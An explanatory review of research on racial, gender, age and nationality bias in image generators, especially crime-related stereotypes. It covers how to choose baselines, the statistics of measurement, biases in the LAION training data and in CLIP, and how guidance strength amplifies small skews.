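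Asking for the opposite trait often didn't remove the stereotype. Pictures of "a rich Bangladeshi person" looked much like pictures of "a poor Bangladeshi person", while rich and poor Swiss people looked clearly different. For 121 of the 135 nationalities, the default picture was closer to the stereotyped version than to a non-stereotyped one, although this count includes very small differences.

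*ViSAGe* tests only one model, from 2022, and its method excludes some of the traits most relevant to crime. Most annotators thought a picture could not show "abusive", for example, so the study can't establish whether the model makes some nationalities look dangerous.

Ghosh and Caliskan found another difference between nationalities by accident. They were generating front-facing photos of people from 27 countries with Stable Diffusion 2.1 when the program began returning black images with a warning about sexual content. They then ran detection software on the pictures of women, which came from prompts that asked only for a photo of a woman from each country. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for sexualized content was 0.77 for Venezuelan women, 0.39 for Indian women and 0.16 for British women.

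### Black girls depicted as older

Adultification is the tendency to see Black girls as older, more mature and more to blame than White girls of the same age. It can lead to harsher punishment by schools and police. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (Castleman and Korolova, 2025) tested four image generators for it. The prompts asked for a Black or White girl aged 10, 14 or 18 in a dress, and included an adjective about her attractiveness. Each model made 360 images, and 192 people in the United States estimated the girls' ages, giving six estimates per image.

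The table shows how many years older the Black girls looked than the White girls. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Age in prompt | Meta's generator | Playground v2.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −1.2* | −0.4 |
| 14 | +1.2* | +0.8 | −0.5 | −2.7 |
| 18 | +2.2* | +3.5* | +2.5* | −0.5 |

Castleman and Korolova conclude that image generators depict Black girls as older, but this holds for only some of the models. The gap is clearest at age 18, where three of the four models show it. At age 10, Stable Diffusion made Black girls look younger. Annotators also judged Black girls' clothes more revealing in Playground's images and, less consistently, in Meta's, but not in those of the other two models.

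Annotator bias alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Earlier studies found that people overestimate the ages of Black children, but the annotators rated every model's images by the same method, and FLUX's images showed no significant gap. The wording of the prompts is a more serious limitation, since a prompt for a girl doing her homework, for example, might give different results.

Young Black women are also rare when the prompt doesn't specify race. They made up 1.3% of the neutral faces in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, and four of the eight models drew none in 1,000 images. Separate counts of race and gender can hide this. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew Black people in 13.9% of its images and women in 17.2%, but young Black women in only 0.6%. If race, gender and age had been independent, the figure would have been about 2.3%.

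### Who gets the bad role in a story?

*Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested image generators with 140 prompts, half in English and half in Korean. Each prompt describes two people without specifying which of them does something foolish or unkind. In one, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book an Uber, and one of them is struggling with the app. The prompts covered age, disability, gender, physical appearance, race and nationality, religion, and social class. Each model generated every scene as a photo, a storyboard and a four-panel comic. The researchers judged who appeared in the foolish or unkind role: the person the stereotype suggests, the other person, or neither.

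This is one of the few studies to test recent commercial models: GPT Image 1.5 and 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Gemini 3 Pro Image. The table averages their results. The last column leaves out the neutral pictures and shows how often the models followed the stereotype when they assigned the role.

| Language and format | Follows stereotype | Reverses stereotype | Neutral | Follows stereotype when role assigned |
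|---|---|---|---|---|
| English photo | 21% | 13% | 66% | 61% |
| English storyboard | 34% | 30% | 36% | 54% |
| English comic | 42% | 41% | 17% | 51% |
| Korean photo | 32% | 9% | 59% | 78% |
| Korean storyboard | 40% | 21% | 39% | 65% |
| Korean comic | 46% | 34% | 19% | 58% |

Park and colleagues argue that comics amplify stereotypes, because in English, comics follow them about twice as often as photos do. The last column suggests a different explanation. A comic has to tell a story, so the models nearly always have to choose who struggles with the app. In English comics, their choices went against the stereotype almost as often as they followed it. Users still see more stereotyped pictures in comics, but the models' choices are less lopsided there than in photos.

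These averages combine seven kinds of stereotype, which the researchers don't report separately. If a model followed stereotypes about class but reversed those about race, the two could cancel out in the average. FLUX.1-dev and SDXL rarely followed the stereotypes, mainly because they couldn't draw the scenes well enough to show who had which role.

The stories also contain biases that don't show up in this count. In one scenario, a truck driver and an optometrist agree to help with a church fundraiser, and one of them turns out to be useless. The models showed the truck driver as confused or incompetent when they gave him that role, but blamed a busy schedule when they gave it to the optometrist.

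### Older people

Generators rarely draw older people unless prompted to. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* divided its neutral faces into 24 combinations of gender, race and age. Eight combinations almost never appeared, and seven of those were of people aged 60 or over. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) found a similar pattern when participants rated images made from positive and negative prompts about appearance. They judged 74% of the people pictured to be between 18 and 34.

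Image generators draw older people when the prompt contains negative words. All three models that Fraser and colleagues tested drew young people for "likable" and older people for "unpleasant", although surveys find that North Americans generally see older people as warmer than younger ones. Older women were rare, and no adjective led Midjourney to draw mainly older women. In the emotion study, "angry" mostly added people in their forties and fifties rather than people over 60. The link between negative words and older men may help explain why Porikli and Porikli's labellers judged so many of the terrorists drawn by Stable Diffusion 1.5 to be seniors.

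Studies conflict on how image generators depict older people. *Recapitulation of Ageism in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images* found that DALL-E 2 repeatedly showed older adults with little diversity and mostly negative or neutral emotions. But *Biases in an artificial intelligence image-generator's depictions of healthy aging and Alzheimer's* found that DALL-E 3 showed positive emotions more often for older adults than for comparison prompts. OpenAI may have changed how its newer model depicts old age, or the difference may come from the prompts. Prompts about dementia produced more negative emotions in both DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, and both models tended to show people with dementia sitting down.

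Stories and videos can also contain stereotypes about older people's abilities. Park and colleagues describe photos in which an older adult looks frustrated while using a mobile app. They also used OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro and Google's Veo 3.1 to make eight videos in which a 22-year-old and a 50-year-old apply for a job at a design agency, and the agency hires the one with more new ideas. In seven of the videos, the younger applicant was the creative one.

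## Compared with what is a skew a distortion?

SDXL drew a Black person in roughly 50% to 58% of its pictures of "a criminal". Whether that is a distortion depends on the baseline, the distribution an auditor compares it with. A skew can look large against one baseline and small against another. Auditors have used three baselines: the people the same model draws for "a person", the model's training images, and statistics about real people.

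### The model's own default

Comparing images of "a criminal" with images of "a person" isolates the effect of the word "criminal". SDXL drew Black people in 33% of its images of "a person", so "criminal" seems to add about 17 to 25 percentage points. This comparison needs no outside data, but it can't show whether the racial mix in images of "a person" is reasonable. If a model draws nearly everyone as White by default, almost any word that changes the mix will add people from other groups.

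Balestri's audit of Gemini and GPT Image showed that the default depends on wording, so the choice of neutral prompt can change the result. Gemini drew at least 86% women for each of the four near-synonyms, so an auditor would reach much the same conclusion about gender with any of them. GPT Image drew men in 64% of images for "a person" but 92% for "an individual". Suppose it drew men in 95% of its images of criminals. The crime word would then seem to add 31 points compared with "a person" but 3 compared with "an individual". Gemini's skin tones also vary with the wording, averaging 5.1 on the Monk scale for "a person" and 4.2 for "a human being". Auditors should probably run several neutral prompts and report the results for each.

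### The training data

A comparison with the training data shows whether a model exaggerates what it learned. Researchers call a skew in the output that is larger than the skew in the baseline amplification. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured it for gender in 62 occupations. They compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with captioned pictures from LAION, the public collection on which its developers trained it. If $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated images and $T$ the percentage in the training images, amplification is

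$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

Women appeared in 25% of the training images of engineers and 10% of the generated ones. The distance from an even 50% split therefore grew from 25 points to 40, an amplification of 15 points. The average amplification across all occupations was 12.57 points.

Most of that average came from comparing captions and prompts that weren't alike. People who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender for 68% of the female mechanics in the training data, but for only 30% of the male ones. The researchers' prompts never stated a gender, so the fairer comparison is with captions that don't either. Women made up 10% of the engineers whose captions didn't state a gender, the same share as in the generated images. Leaving out captions with gender words lowered the average amplification to 8.66 points, and then choosing captions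 that closely resembled the prompts lowered it to 4.35.

Seshadri and colleagues left out occupations that skewed one way in the training data and the other way in the generated images, so their averages miss some of the model's mistakes. They also didn't test crime words, which could have the same problem. They found that captions containing "president" included heads of companies and sports clubs, while the model drew national leaders. Captions containing "terrorist" may likewise describe particular events and people, while a prompt names only a type.

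Low amplification doesn't make a model's output harmless. A model that faithfully reproduces a stereotyped collection of pictures still produces stereotyped pictures.

### Population statistics

Comparing the pictures with real people shows whether they are accurate, but only if someone has counted those people, as governments have for jobs. Bloomberg found that about 3% of the judges in Stable Diffusion's images were women, compared with 34% of actual US judges.

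*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach beyond jobs. A proxy is a feature that doesn't mention race but correlates with it. US courts and agencies already accept proxies as evidence of discrimination, for example when a lender refuses mortgages because of an applicant's neighbourhood. The researchers wrote prompts for a person with a given occupation, surname, or home town or region, using 50 examples of each. They used census data to determine the expected racial mix for each prompt. Three models made 100 images per prompt in the style of an ID photo, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the race of each person.

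They then calculated the total variation distance between the output and the census. The distance averaged 0.310 for Flux Schnell, 0.312 for Google's Imagen 4 Fast and 0.452 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. For Flux, this means about 31% of the images would have to change category to match the census. The researchers deliberately chose jobs, places and names with high shares of particular groups, so these averages don't describe typical prompts.

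All three models drew too few Black people. Imagen drew 172 in the whole test, about 1% of its images. It fell short of the census share of Black people for every prompt where that share was above 5%, and drew mostly White people for "a person from Baltimore". All three models gave accurate results for surnames strongly tied to a national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim.

A single measure of distance from the census doesn't show how the models' skews differ. Flux and Imagen have nearly the same score, but Imagen overrepresented White people more. Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census partly because it drew many Asian people, including for "a CEO". The researchers point out that its racial mix looks more like the world's population than that of the United States. It also drew the darkest and most varied skin tones. In all three models, the people labelled Black looked more alike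 than people in other groups did, which a count of racial shares would not show.

Mucher and colleagues don't treat the census as the right target. Only 5% of US lawyers are Black, and a model that reproduced that share would be accurate but would reinforce the long-standing exclusion of Black people from the profession. Their method also can't be applied directly to "a criminal", because no census counts criminals, and the nearest substitute is a count of prisoners.

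### Bloomberg's inmates

Let $p$ be a group's share of the output and $q$ its share of the baseline. There are three common ways to express the gap:

$$\text{difference} = p - q \qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{p}{q} \qquad \text{odds ratio} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}$$

In Bloomberg's test of the word "inmate", $p$, the share of images with darker skin, is a little over 80%. For $q$, Bloomberg cited the Federal Bureau of Prisons and reported that people of color make up "less than half" of the US prison population, which is misleading. Mueller and Kluckow (2025) found in the US government report *Prisoners in 2023* that 33% of sentenced state and federal prisoners were Black, 31% White and 23% Hispanic. Counting everyone except non-Hispanic White people as people of color gives 69%. The result is similar for federal prisons alone, where 30% of prisoners were White in September 2025, according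 to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Individuals in the Federal Bureau of Prisons*.

Bloomberg's figure probably comes from a table that counts most Hispanic prisoners as White. The Federal Bureau of Prisons reports race on its *Inmate Race* page and ethnicity on a separate page. The distinction matters because the White and Hispanic categories overlap. In an older table, the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Characteristics of Federal prisoners*, 58.6% of federal prisoners in 1996 were White by race and 28.4% were Hispanic.

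"Inmate" can also mean someone in a local jail, where people await trial or serve short sentences. The jail population was 47% White in 2023, according to government figures reproduced in Drug Policy Facts' *Race and Prisons*. The table shows how the baseline changes the result when $p$ is 80%.

| Baseline | Share | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black prisoners only | 33% | 47 points | 2.4 | 8.1 |
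| Bloomberg's "less than half", taken as 50% | 50% | 30 points | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Jail inmates who are not White | 53% | 27 points | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Prisoners who are not non-Hispanic White | 69% | 11 points | 1.2 | 1.8 |

None of these baselines measures skin tone, which is what Bloomberg measured in the pictures. Many Hispanic people have light skin, so the share of prisoners with darker skin is probably between 33% and 69%. Stable Diffusion therefore probably exaggerated that share, but nobody can say precisely by how much. Official figures are also uncertain. Sabol, Johnson and Lynch (2024) found that Hispanic people were nearly three times or 1.5 times as likely as White people to be in prison in 2020, depending on the data source.

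The three formulas also have different weaknesses. A ratio can't grow much when the baseline is high. With a baseline of 69%, even a model that drew only darker-skinned inmates would score 1.45. The odds ratio avoids this, but it makes small gaps near 0% or 100% look large, and readers easily mistake an odds ratio of 4 for "four times as many". In the GLEaN data, 96% of SDXL's inmates were men, compared with 93% of real prisoners. That 3-point gap has an odds ratio of 1.8, the same as the 11-point gap in the last row of the table. Reporting both shares and the difference is usually clearest.

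### Chance and mislabelling

Two runs of the same prompt rarely give exactly the same share. For $n$ independent images, the usual 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A share of 80% has a 95% margin of sampling error of about 4.5 points either way with 300 images and 17.5 points with 20. If the baseline is 69%, chance alone therefore can't explain Bloomberg's result, but it could if Bloomberg had made only 20 images.

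Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, generated four images per prompt. For "a thug", a model based on SDXL generated four Black faces. A model that generated Black faces half the time would produce four out of four once in 16 attempts on average, so the result is only suggestive.

More images don't fix mislabelling. Suppose software correctly recognizes a fraction $s$ of the faces in a group and wrongly puts a fraction $f$ of all other faces in that group. The share it reports is then

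$$p_{\text{reported}} = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

With $s$ = 90% and $f$ = 5%, a true share of 2% becomes 6.7%, and a true share of 80% becomes 73%. Errors of this kind make rare groups look more common and large majorities look smaller.

People don't agree perfectly on perceived race. Mucher and colleagues had two members of their team label 300 images and measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.786 between the two people and averaged 0.715 between them and Gemini. It was only 0.463 for the Hispanic category, and most of the disagreements were between Hispanic and White. This is a particular problem for crime prompts, because nearly a quarter of US prisoners are Hispanic and some of the stereotypes concern Latin American immigrants.

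The labelling software may also share errors with the generator. Seshadri and colleagues labelled gender with CLIP, whose text encoder is part of Stable Diffusion, and Mucher and colleagues used one Google model to label the output of another.

Measuring skin tone avoids the problem of racial categories but has problems of its own. The Fitzpatrick scale, which Bloomberg used, was designed to classify skin's reaction to ultraviolet light and makes finer distinctions among light skin tones than among dark ones. Balestri tried to correct for lighting by estimating the light's colour from bright parts of the background, and excluded eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips from the measurement but still counted blush on the cheeks as skin.

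Balestri's data also show how far skin tone and perceived race can diverge. About 15% of the people in Gemini's images had Fitzpatrick types 4 to 6, which Bloomberg counted as darker skin, but the software labelled only 4% as anything other than white. At least 11% therefore had darker skin but were labelled white, and an auditor who took darker skin to mean non-white would have misclassified all of them.

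### Do generators only mirror crime statistics?

A common reply to these audits, that the pictures are unpleasant but true, has some merit. According to Mueller and Kluckow, US prisons hold 1,218 of every 100,000 Black adults and 231 of every 100,000 White adults, a fivefold difference. Bloomberg itself suggested that this might explain why Stable Diffusion drew five darker-skinned inmates for every lighter-skinned one.

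Although Black Americans are imprisoned at five times the rate of White Americans, White Americans outnumber them by nearly five to one, so the prison population has about as many White people as Black people. A model that mirrored US prisons would draw a Black person about a third of the time. SDXL drew one in at least half of its pictures of "a criminal".

It isn't clear that a model should mirror US prisons. Bloomberg defends using American data by arguing that much of the internet, and therefore much of the training data, comes from the United States. That is a reasonable argument about what a model is likely to have learned, but a weaker one about what "a criminal" looks like to a user in Germany or Brazil.

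Prison data also cover only people whom police arrested and courts convicted and imprisoned, which leaves out many people who commit fraud or drive drunk. Bloomberg notes that racial bias in policing and sentencing accounts for part of the gap in incarceration rates between Black and White Americans. Annual counts give more weight to people with long sentences, since someone who serves ten years appears in ten of them.

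There isn't even an agreed population of terrorists for an image generator to mirror, because the mix depends on the country, the period and whether one counts attacks, deaths or convictions. Bloomberg cites a 2017 US government report that found radical Islamic extremists had committed 23 deadly attacks in the United States since September 11, 2001, and far-right extremists nearly three times as many. By that count, Islamic extremists committed roughly a quarter of the attacks by the two groups. A count by ideology also doesn't show what the attackers looked like, since a person of any race can be an Islamic extremist. Other counts could give a very different mix, but it's hard to think of one that would justify SDXL's 10,000 terrorists without a single White person.

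Even a perfectly accurate picture of prisoners would say little about the groups they come from. Consider an invented country where a minority makes up 10% of the population and 30% of prisoners, and where 0.5% of all people are in prison. Among 100,000 people, 10,000 belong to the minority and 500 are in prison, of whom 150 belong to the minority. The share of the minority in prison is

$$P(\text{prison} \mid \text{group}) = \frac{P(\text{group} \mid \text{prison}) \times P(\text{prison})}{P(\text{group})} = \frac{0.30 \times 0.005}{0.10} = 1.5\%$$

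If a minority makes up 30% of prisoners but only 1.5% of its members are in prison, a generator that drew the minority in 30% of its pictures of prisoners would match the statistics. A viewer who concluded from those pictures that members of the minority are probably criminals would still be badly wrong.

The American figures are similar. About 98.8% of Black adults were not serving a prison sentence of more than a year at the end of 2023. Even among Black men aged 40 to 44, the age group with the highest imprisonment rate, the figure was about 96%. More people go to prison at some point in their lives than are there on any one date, but the single-date figure is the right comparison for statistics about who is in prison now.

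The reply is strongest against people who want every group to appear equally often. Women make up 7% of US prisoners, so a generator that drew women in half its pictures of prisoners would overstate their share sevenfold. Peinl criticizes earlier research for assuming, without argument, that equal shares are desirable, and he opposes showing women in criminal scenes more often than the statistics warrant. He uses the example of Germany, where women are 18% of the people courts sentence but 5.6% of those in jail. A generator asked for "a criminal" could reasonably match either figure, but the jail figure is a much clearer match for "a prisoner."

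## Where do the associations come from?

Image generators learn from captioned pictures, mostly taken from the web, not from prison statistics. Many also rely on an encoder that learned from similar pictures. Settings used during generation can then turn a modest bias into a strong one. Researchers have studied all three causes, but far more thoroughly for gender than for race. Nobody has yet traced a specific result, such as SDXL depicting most criminals as Black, to its source.

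### Crime words in the training data

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) audits a public collection of about 400 million pictures from the web, with their captions. The first versions of Stable Diffusion learned from parts of a larger collection, LAION-5B, which the researchers expect to contain a similar mix of subjects.

Software first drew a box around every person it could find. The researchers dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, which left about 200 million people in 107.5 million pictures. Three AI models then labelled perceived gender and race in samples of several million boxes. The researchers trained two classifiers, almost entirely on examples where all three models agreed, and ran them on every box. Two human annotators also labelled 648 pictures. On race, the classifier agreed with the annotators about as well as the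 annotators agreed with each other (kappa of 0.64 and 0.65, respectively).

To find pictures connected with crime, the researchers searched the captions for 63 words, including "thief", "terrorist", "bribery" and "arrest". They left out pictures with mixed or unclear groups. For each group, they compared its share of the pictures with crime words, $q_{\text{crime}}$, with its share of the whole collection, $q_{\text{all}}$:

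$$\Delta = \frac{q_{\text{crime}} - q_{\text{all}}}{q_{\text{all}}}$$

A value of +100% means that the group's share doubles.

| Group | Change with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

If men appear in roughly half of the pictures that show only one gender, a 57% increase brings them to nearly four-fifths. Black and Middle Eastern people also appear more often, and these are the groups that SDXL drew most often for "a criminal" and "a terrorist".

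However, the changes in the table are relative, and White people outnumber Black people about four to one in LAION-400M. Applying those changes still leaves about two White people for every Black person in pictures with crime words. Most of the people SDXL drew for "a criminal" were Black. If its training data looked like LAION-400M, the model must have strengthened the association considerably, although the ratio for the word "criminal" alone could differ from the average for 63 words.

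Many of the people in these pictures probably aren't offenders. The list includes "homicide", "prosecution" and "acquittal", so a picture might show a victim, a detective or a lawyer. It also includes "battery", which could match pictures of people holding power tools. A model may still learn the association, because training pairs a whole picture with a whole caption and nothing in the pair marks who committed the crime. A photo of a murdered Black man's family could therefore strengthen the link between Black faces and the word "homicide".

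Captions also differ in tone. Sentiment-analysis software rated 33% of the non-neutral captions for pictures of men negative, compared with 21% for pictures of women. Among racial groups, Middle Eastern people had the highest share of negative captions, at 40%. The topics most strongly associated with Middle Eastern men included firearms and the military, while those for Black men included basketball, football and assault.

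Even without a crime word, the collection contains more men than women (42% and 35% of the boxes). This may help explain why, in *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023), Stable Diffusion's images for neutral prompts tended to resemble its images for masculine prompts more than those for feminine ones.

News coverage is a likely source of the crime captions, since words such as "suspect", "arrest" and "indictment" are common on news sites. Media researchers have found that some American local television news overrepresented Black people as suspects compared with arrest records, although the skew varies by place and period. A model trained on pictures from such coverage would pick up the skew. Girrbach and colleagues didn't trace captions to publishers, so this explanation remains untested.

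*What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (2023) offers a small hint that CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures with text, was trained partly on police images. The researchers took a random photo of a man and a woman and drew a circle around each person in turn. With the circle added, CLIP tended to score the photo higher as an image of a "missing person" or a "suspected murderer". The researchers suggest that CLIP learned this from police footage and missing-person reports in which someone had marked a person. This explanation is a guess based on one photo, but it illustrates how a model could associate crime with details that have nothing to do with crime.

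### Crime labels in CLIP

Stable Diffusion encodes prompts with CLIP, an image-text encoder. One half of CLIP turns images into lists of numbers, the other half does the same for text, and training brings the lists for matching images and text closer together. Researchers can also use CLIP as a classifier by giving it a photo and several labels and seeing which label's list is closest to the photo's. The result is always one of the given labels, even if none fits.

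In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) tested CLIP on 10,000 photos of real faces. They used 21 labels: 14 combinations of race and gender, four animal words, and "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". CLIP assigned a crime label to 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women. It also assigned one to about 18% of people aged 20 or under, about 12% of those aged 20 to 60, and nobody over 70.

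The age result depended heavily on the choice of labels. When the researchers added the label "child", the share of 10- to 19-year-olds with a crime or animal label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. For people in their thirties, it barely changed (13.9% to 13.4%). Apart from the crime and animal labels, the original labels described only men and women, so probably none of them fitted a child's face well. This test therefore doesn't show that CLIP makes image generators draw criminals as young.

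The results for race were not what the output audits would suggest.

| Perceived race | Crime label | Animal label |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

CLIP labelled White faces as criminal more often than Black ones. Part of the reason is that each face could receive only one label, and CLIP gave 14.4% of Black faces an animal label, which is itself a degrading error. But even among faces without an animal label, about 19% of Black faces and 26% of White faces received a crime label. Another possible reason is that captions rarely mention that someone is white, which would make CLIP less likely to label a White man's face "white man". Girrbach and colleagues cite this test as agreeing with their own findings for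 Black and Middle Eastern people, but White faces received crime labels more often than either group.

In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024), Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues tested whether more training data makes the problem better or worse. They compared downloadable CLIP-type models of the same design, trained on either 400 million or 2 billion image-text pairs from the LAION collections. The test photos showed 597 people with neutral expressions and identical grey T-shirts, who had identified their own race and gender. The eight possible labels were "human being", the same four animal words and the same three crime words. The table shows how often two of the models, with 151 million and 428 million parameters, labelled men "criminal".

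| Men | Smaller model, 400M pairs | Smaller model, 2B pairs | Larger model, 400M pairs | Larger model, 2B pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 99% | 80% | 12% | 77% |
| Latino | 98% | 51% | 2% | 71% |
| White | 89% | 33% | 8% | 61% |
| Asian | 89% | 10% | 0% | 29% |

Training on more data made the larger model choose "criminal" far more often and the smaller model choose it less often. The headline figure of a 65% rise for Black men applies only to the larger model, whose probability of choosing "criminal" for them rose by 65 percentage points, from 12% to 77%.

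The gap between Black and White men may matter more than the overall rate at which models classify people as criminals, and more data did not reliably reduce it. With more data, the gap grew from about 4 to 16 points in the larger model and from about 10 to 46 points in the smaller one, even though the smaller model classified fewer people as criminals overall. In a third model, the gap shrank slightly.

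The levels themselves are hard to interpret. Few captions describe anyone as "a human being", and a neutral headshot in a grey T-shirt looks a lot like a mugshot, so "criminal" may have been the closest of eight poor options. Birhane and colleagues warn that different labels or wording could easily reverse the results.

It is also unclear how much of this bias reaches the pictures. These tests use both halves of CLIP, but a generator uses only the text half and learns separately how to turn the encoded prompt into a face. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) found that Stable Diffusion models with a CLIP text encoder learn human-like biases in judging character from faces. In SDXL-Turbo, these biases intersected with racial ones. The generators may have picked up these biases from CLIP, but they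 could also have learned them from their own training pictures. Training the same generator with two different encoders would be a better test of CLIP's influence.

### How guidance strengthens a tilt

Even a generator that has learned only a slight association can produce very lopsided pictures, because of the guidance setting. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the usual method. At each step, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$. The program then exaggerates the difference:

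$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + s\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\right]$$

At strength $s = 1$, this is just the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Higher values usually give clearer pictures that fit the prompt better, and 7.5 is a common setting for Stable Diffusion. (Ho and Salimans write the strength as $1 + w$, so 7.5 corresponds to $w = 6.5$ in their notation.)

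Under ideal conditions, guidance would produce a picture $x$ with probability

$$p_s(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\, p(c \mid x)^s$$

Here $p(x)$ is how common the picture is without a prompt, and $p(c \mid x)$ is how well the prompt fits the picture. Guidance raises $p(c \mid x)$ to the power $s$, so small differences in fit become large.

Suppose that two groups, A and B, are equally common without a prompt, and that "a thief" fits pictures of people from group A 1.5 times as well as pictures of people from group B. If the fit is the same for every picture within a group, then

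$$\frac{p_s(A \mid c)}{p_s(B \mid c)} = \frac{0.5}{0.5} \times 1.5^s$$

| Strength $s$ | Odds of A to B | Share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 77% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 7.5 | 20.9 | 95% |

A 60% majority at strength 1 becomes about 95% at strength 7.5, with no change to what the model has learned.

This also shows how a group could be a minority in the training pictures but a majority in the output. In the LAION-400M audit, crime words multiplied the Black share by 1.51 and the White share by 0.78, which raised the ratio of Black to White people by a factor of about 1.9. White people started out four times as common. In the idealised formula, a strength of about 2 would make the two groups equally common, and a strength of 7.5 would make Black people about 35 times as common as White people. The split among SDXL's criminals was probably far less extreme, so the formula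 appears to exaggerate the effect, though it gets the direction right.

Real sampling only approximates the formula. Ho and Salimans point out that the two noise predictions come from an imperfect network, so the difference between them generally doesn't correspond to any real measure of fit. Even with perfect predictions, two standard sampling methods do not produce the idealised distribution under guidance, as Bradley and Nakkiran showed in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024). The program works on noisy pictures at nearly every step, and *What does guidance do?* (2024) notes that exaggerating the fit of noisy pictures is not the same as exaggerating the fit of clean pictures and then adding noise.

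In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues analyzed the effects of guidance in a simplified mathematical model. Guidance exaggerated the features that set prompted pictures apart from unprompted ones. It also pulled the results, up to a limit, toward the single picture the model would make if it started from no noise. The researchers saw both effects in large image generators too. For a crime prompt, this could mean faces that look more menacing and more alike. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) likewise found that images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 became less varied as guidance rose from 3.5 to 7.5.

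Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, tested the effect on demographic groups directly. They split a group's total bias, its share of the output minus its target share, into two parts:

$$\text{total bias} = \underbrace{Q_s - Q_1}_{\text{guidance bias}} + \underbrace{Q_1 - T}_{\text{model bias}}$$

$Q_s$ is the group's share at strength $s$, $Q_1$ is its share at strength 1, and $T$ is the target. In the thief example, with a target of 50%, the model bias is 10 points and the guidance bias is 35 points. If the prompt fits both groups equally well, guidance should in theory leave their shares unchanged.

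In their tests of Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2, the shares drifted as guidance strength changed, and in FLUX.2 the bias grew with stronger guidance. The drift persisted even in a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that earlier researchers had retrained to reduce bias. This work dealt largely with gender and didn't focus on crime words.

Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, found that changing other settings could also increase or reduce bias in the same trained model. They varied the strength of guidance, the number of steps and the amount of fresh noise added during generation, using Stable Diffusion and smaller models trained on deliberately skewed pictures. Two audits of the same generator can therefore reach different results even if both are done correctly.

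### How much does the data explain?

Girrbach and colleagues are often the best source on this question because they compared training data with model output for thousands of words. For each role or trait, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they calculated the share of women in LAION-400M pictures whose captions contained the word. They then generated 100 pictures for the same word with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 and counted the women. A straight line fitted to the two sets of results had an $R^2$ of 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. For CLIP, the $R^2$ ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, depending on the test photos. They summarise this by saying that the data predicts 60–70% of gender bias.

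It would be easy to misread this figure as meaning that 60–70% of the bias comes from the data and the rest from the model. $R^2$ is the fraction of the variation between words that the line accounts for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the share of women the model drew for word $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the share the line predicts, and $\bar{y}$ is the average. Imagine a model that drew 10% women wherever the data had 30%, and 90% wherever the data had 70%. All its points would lie on one line, so $R^2$ would be 1, even though the model exaggerated every skew. A high $R^2$ shows that words with more men in the data also get more men in the output. It doesn't show that the skews are the same size.

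The unexplained third does not necessarily come from the model either. Some of it may reflect labelling errors, or differences between LAION-400M and the pictures Stable Diffusion learned from. Some may come from indirect associations in the training data. If "convict" often appears alongside "prison", and "prison" mostly appears with men, the model could associate convicts with men even if few pictures with "convict" in the caption show a man. Counting the pictures for one word at a time would miss this.

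Seshadri and colleagues measured how much image generation amplified the skews in the training data. When they chose training captions that resembled their prompts, they still found an average amplification of 4.35 points. They then removed the remaining mismatch by using the training captions as prompts. Amplification fell to 0.68 points overall and to 2.05 points for captions that didn't mention gender.

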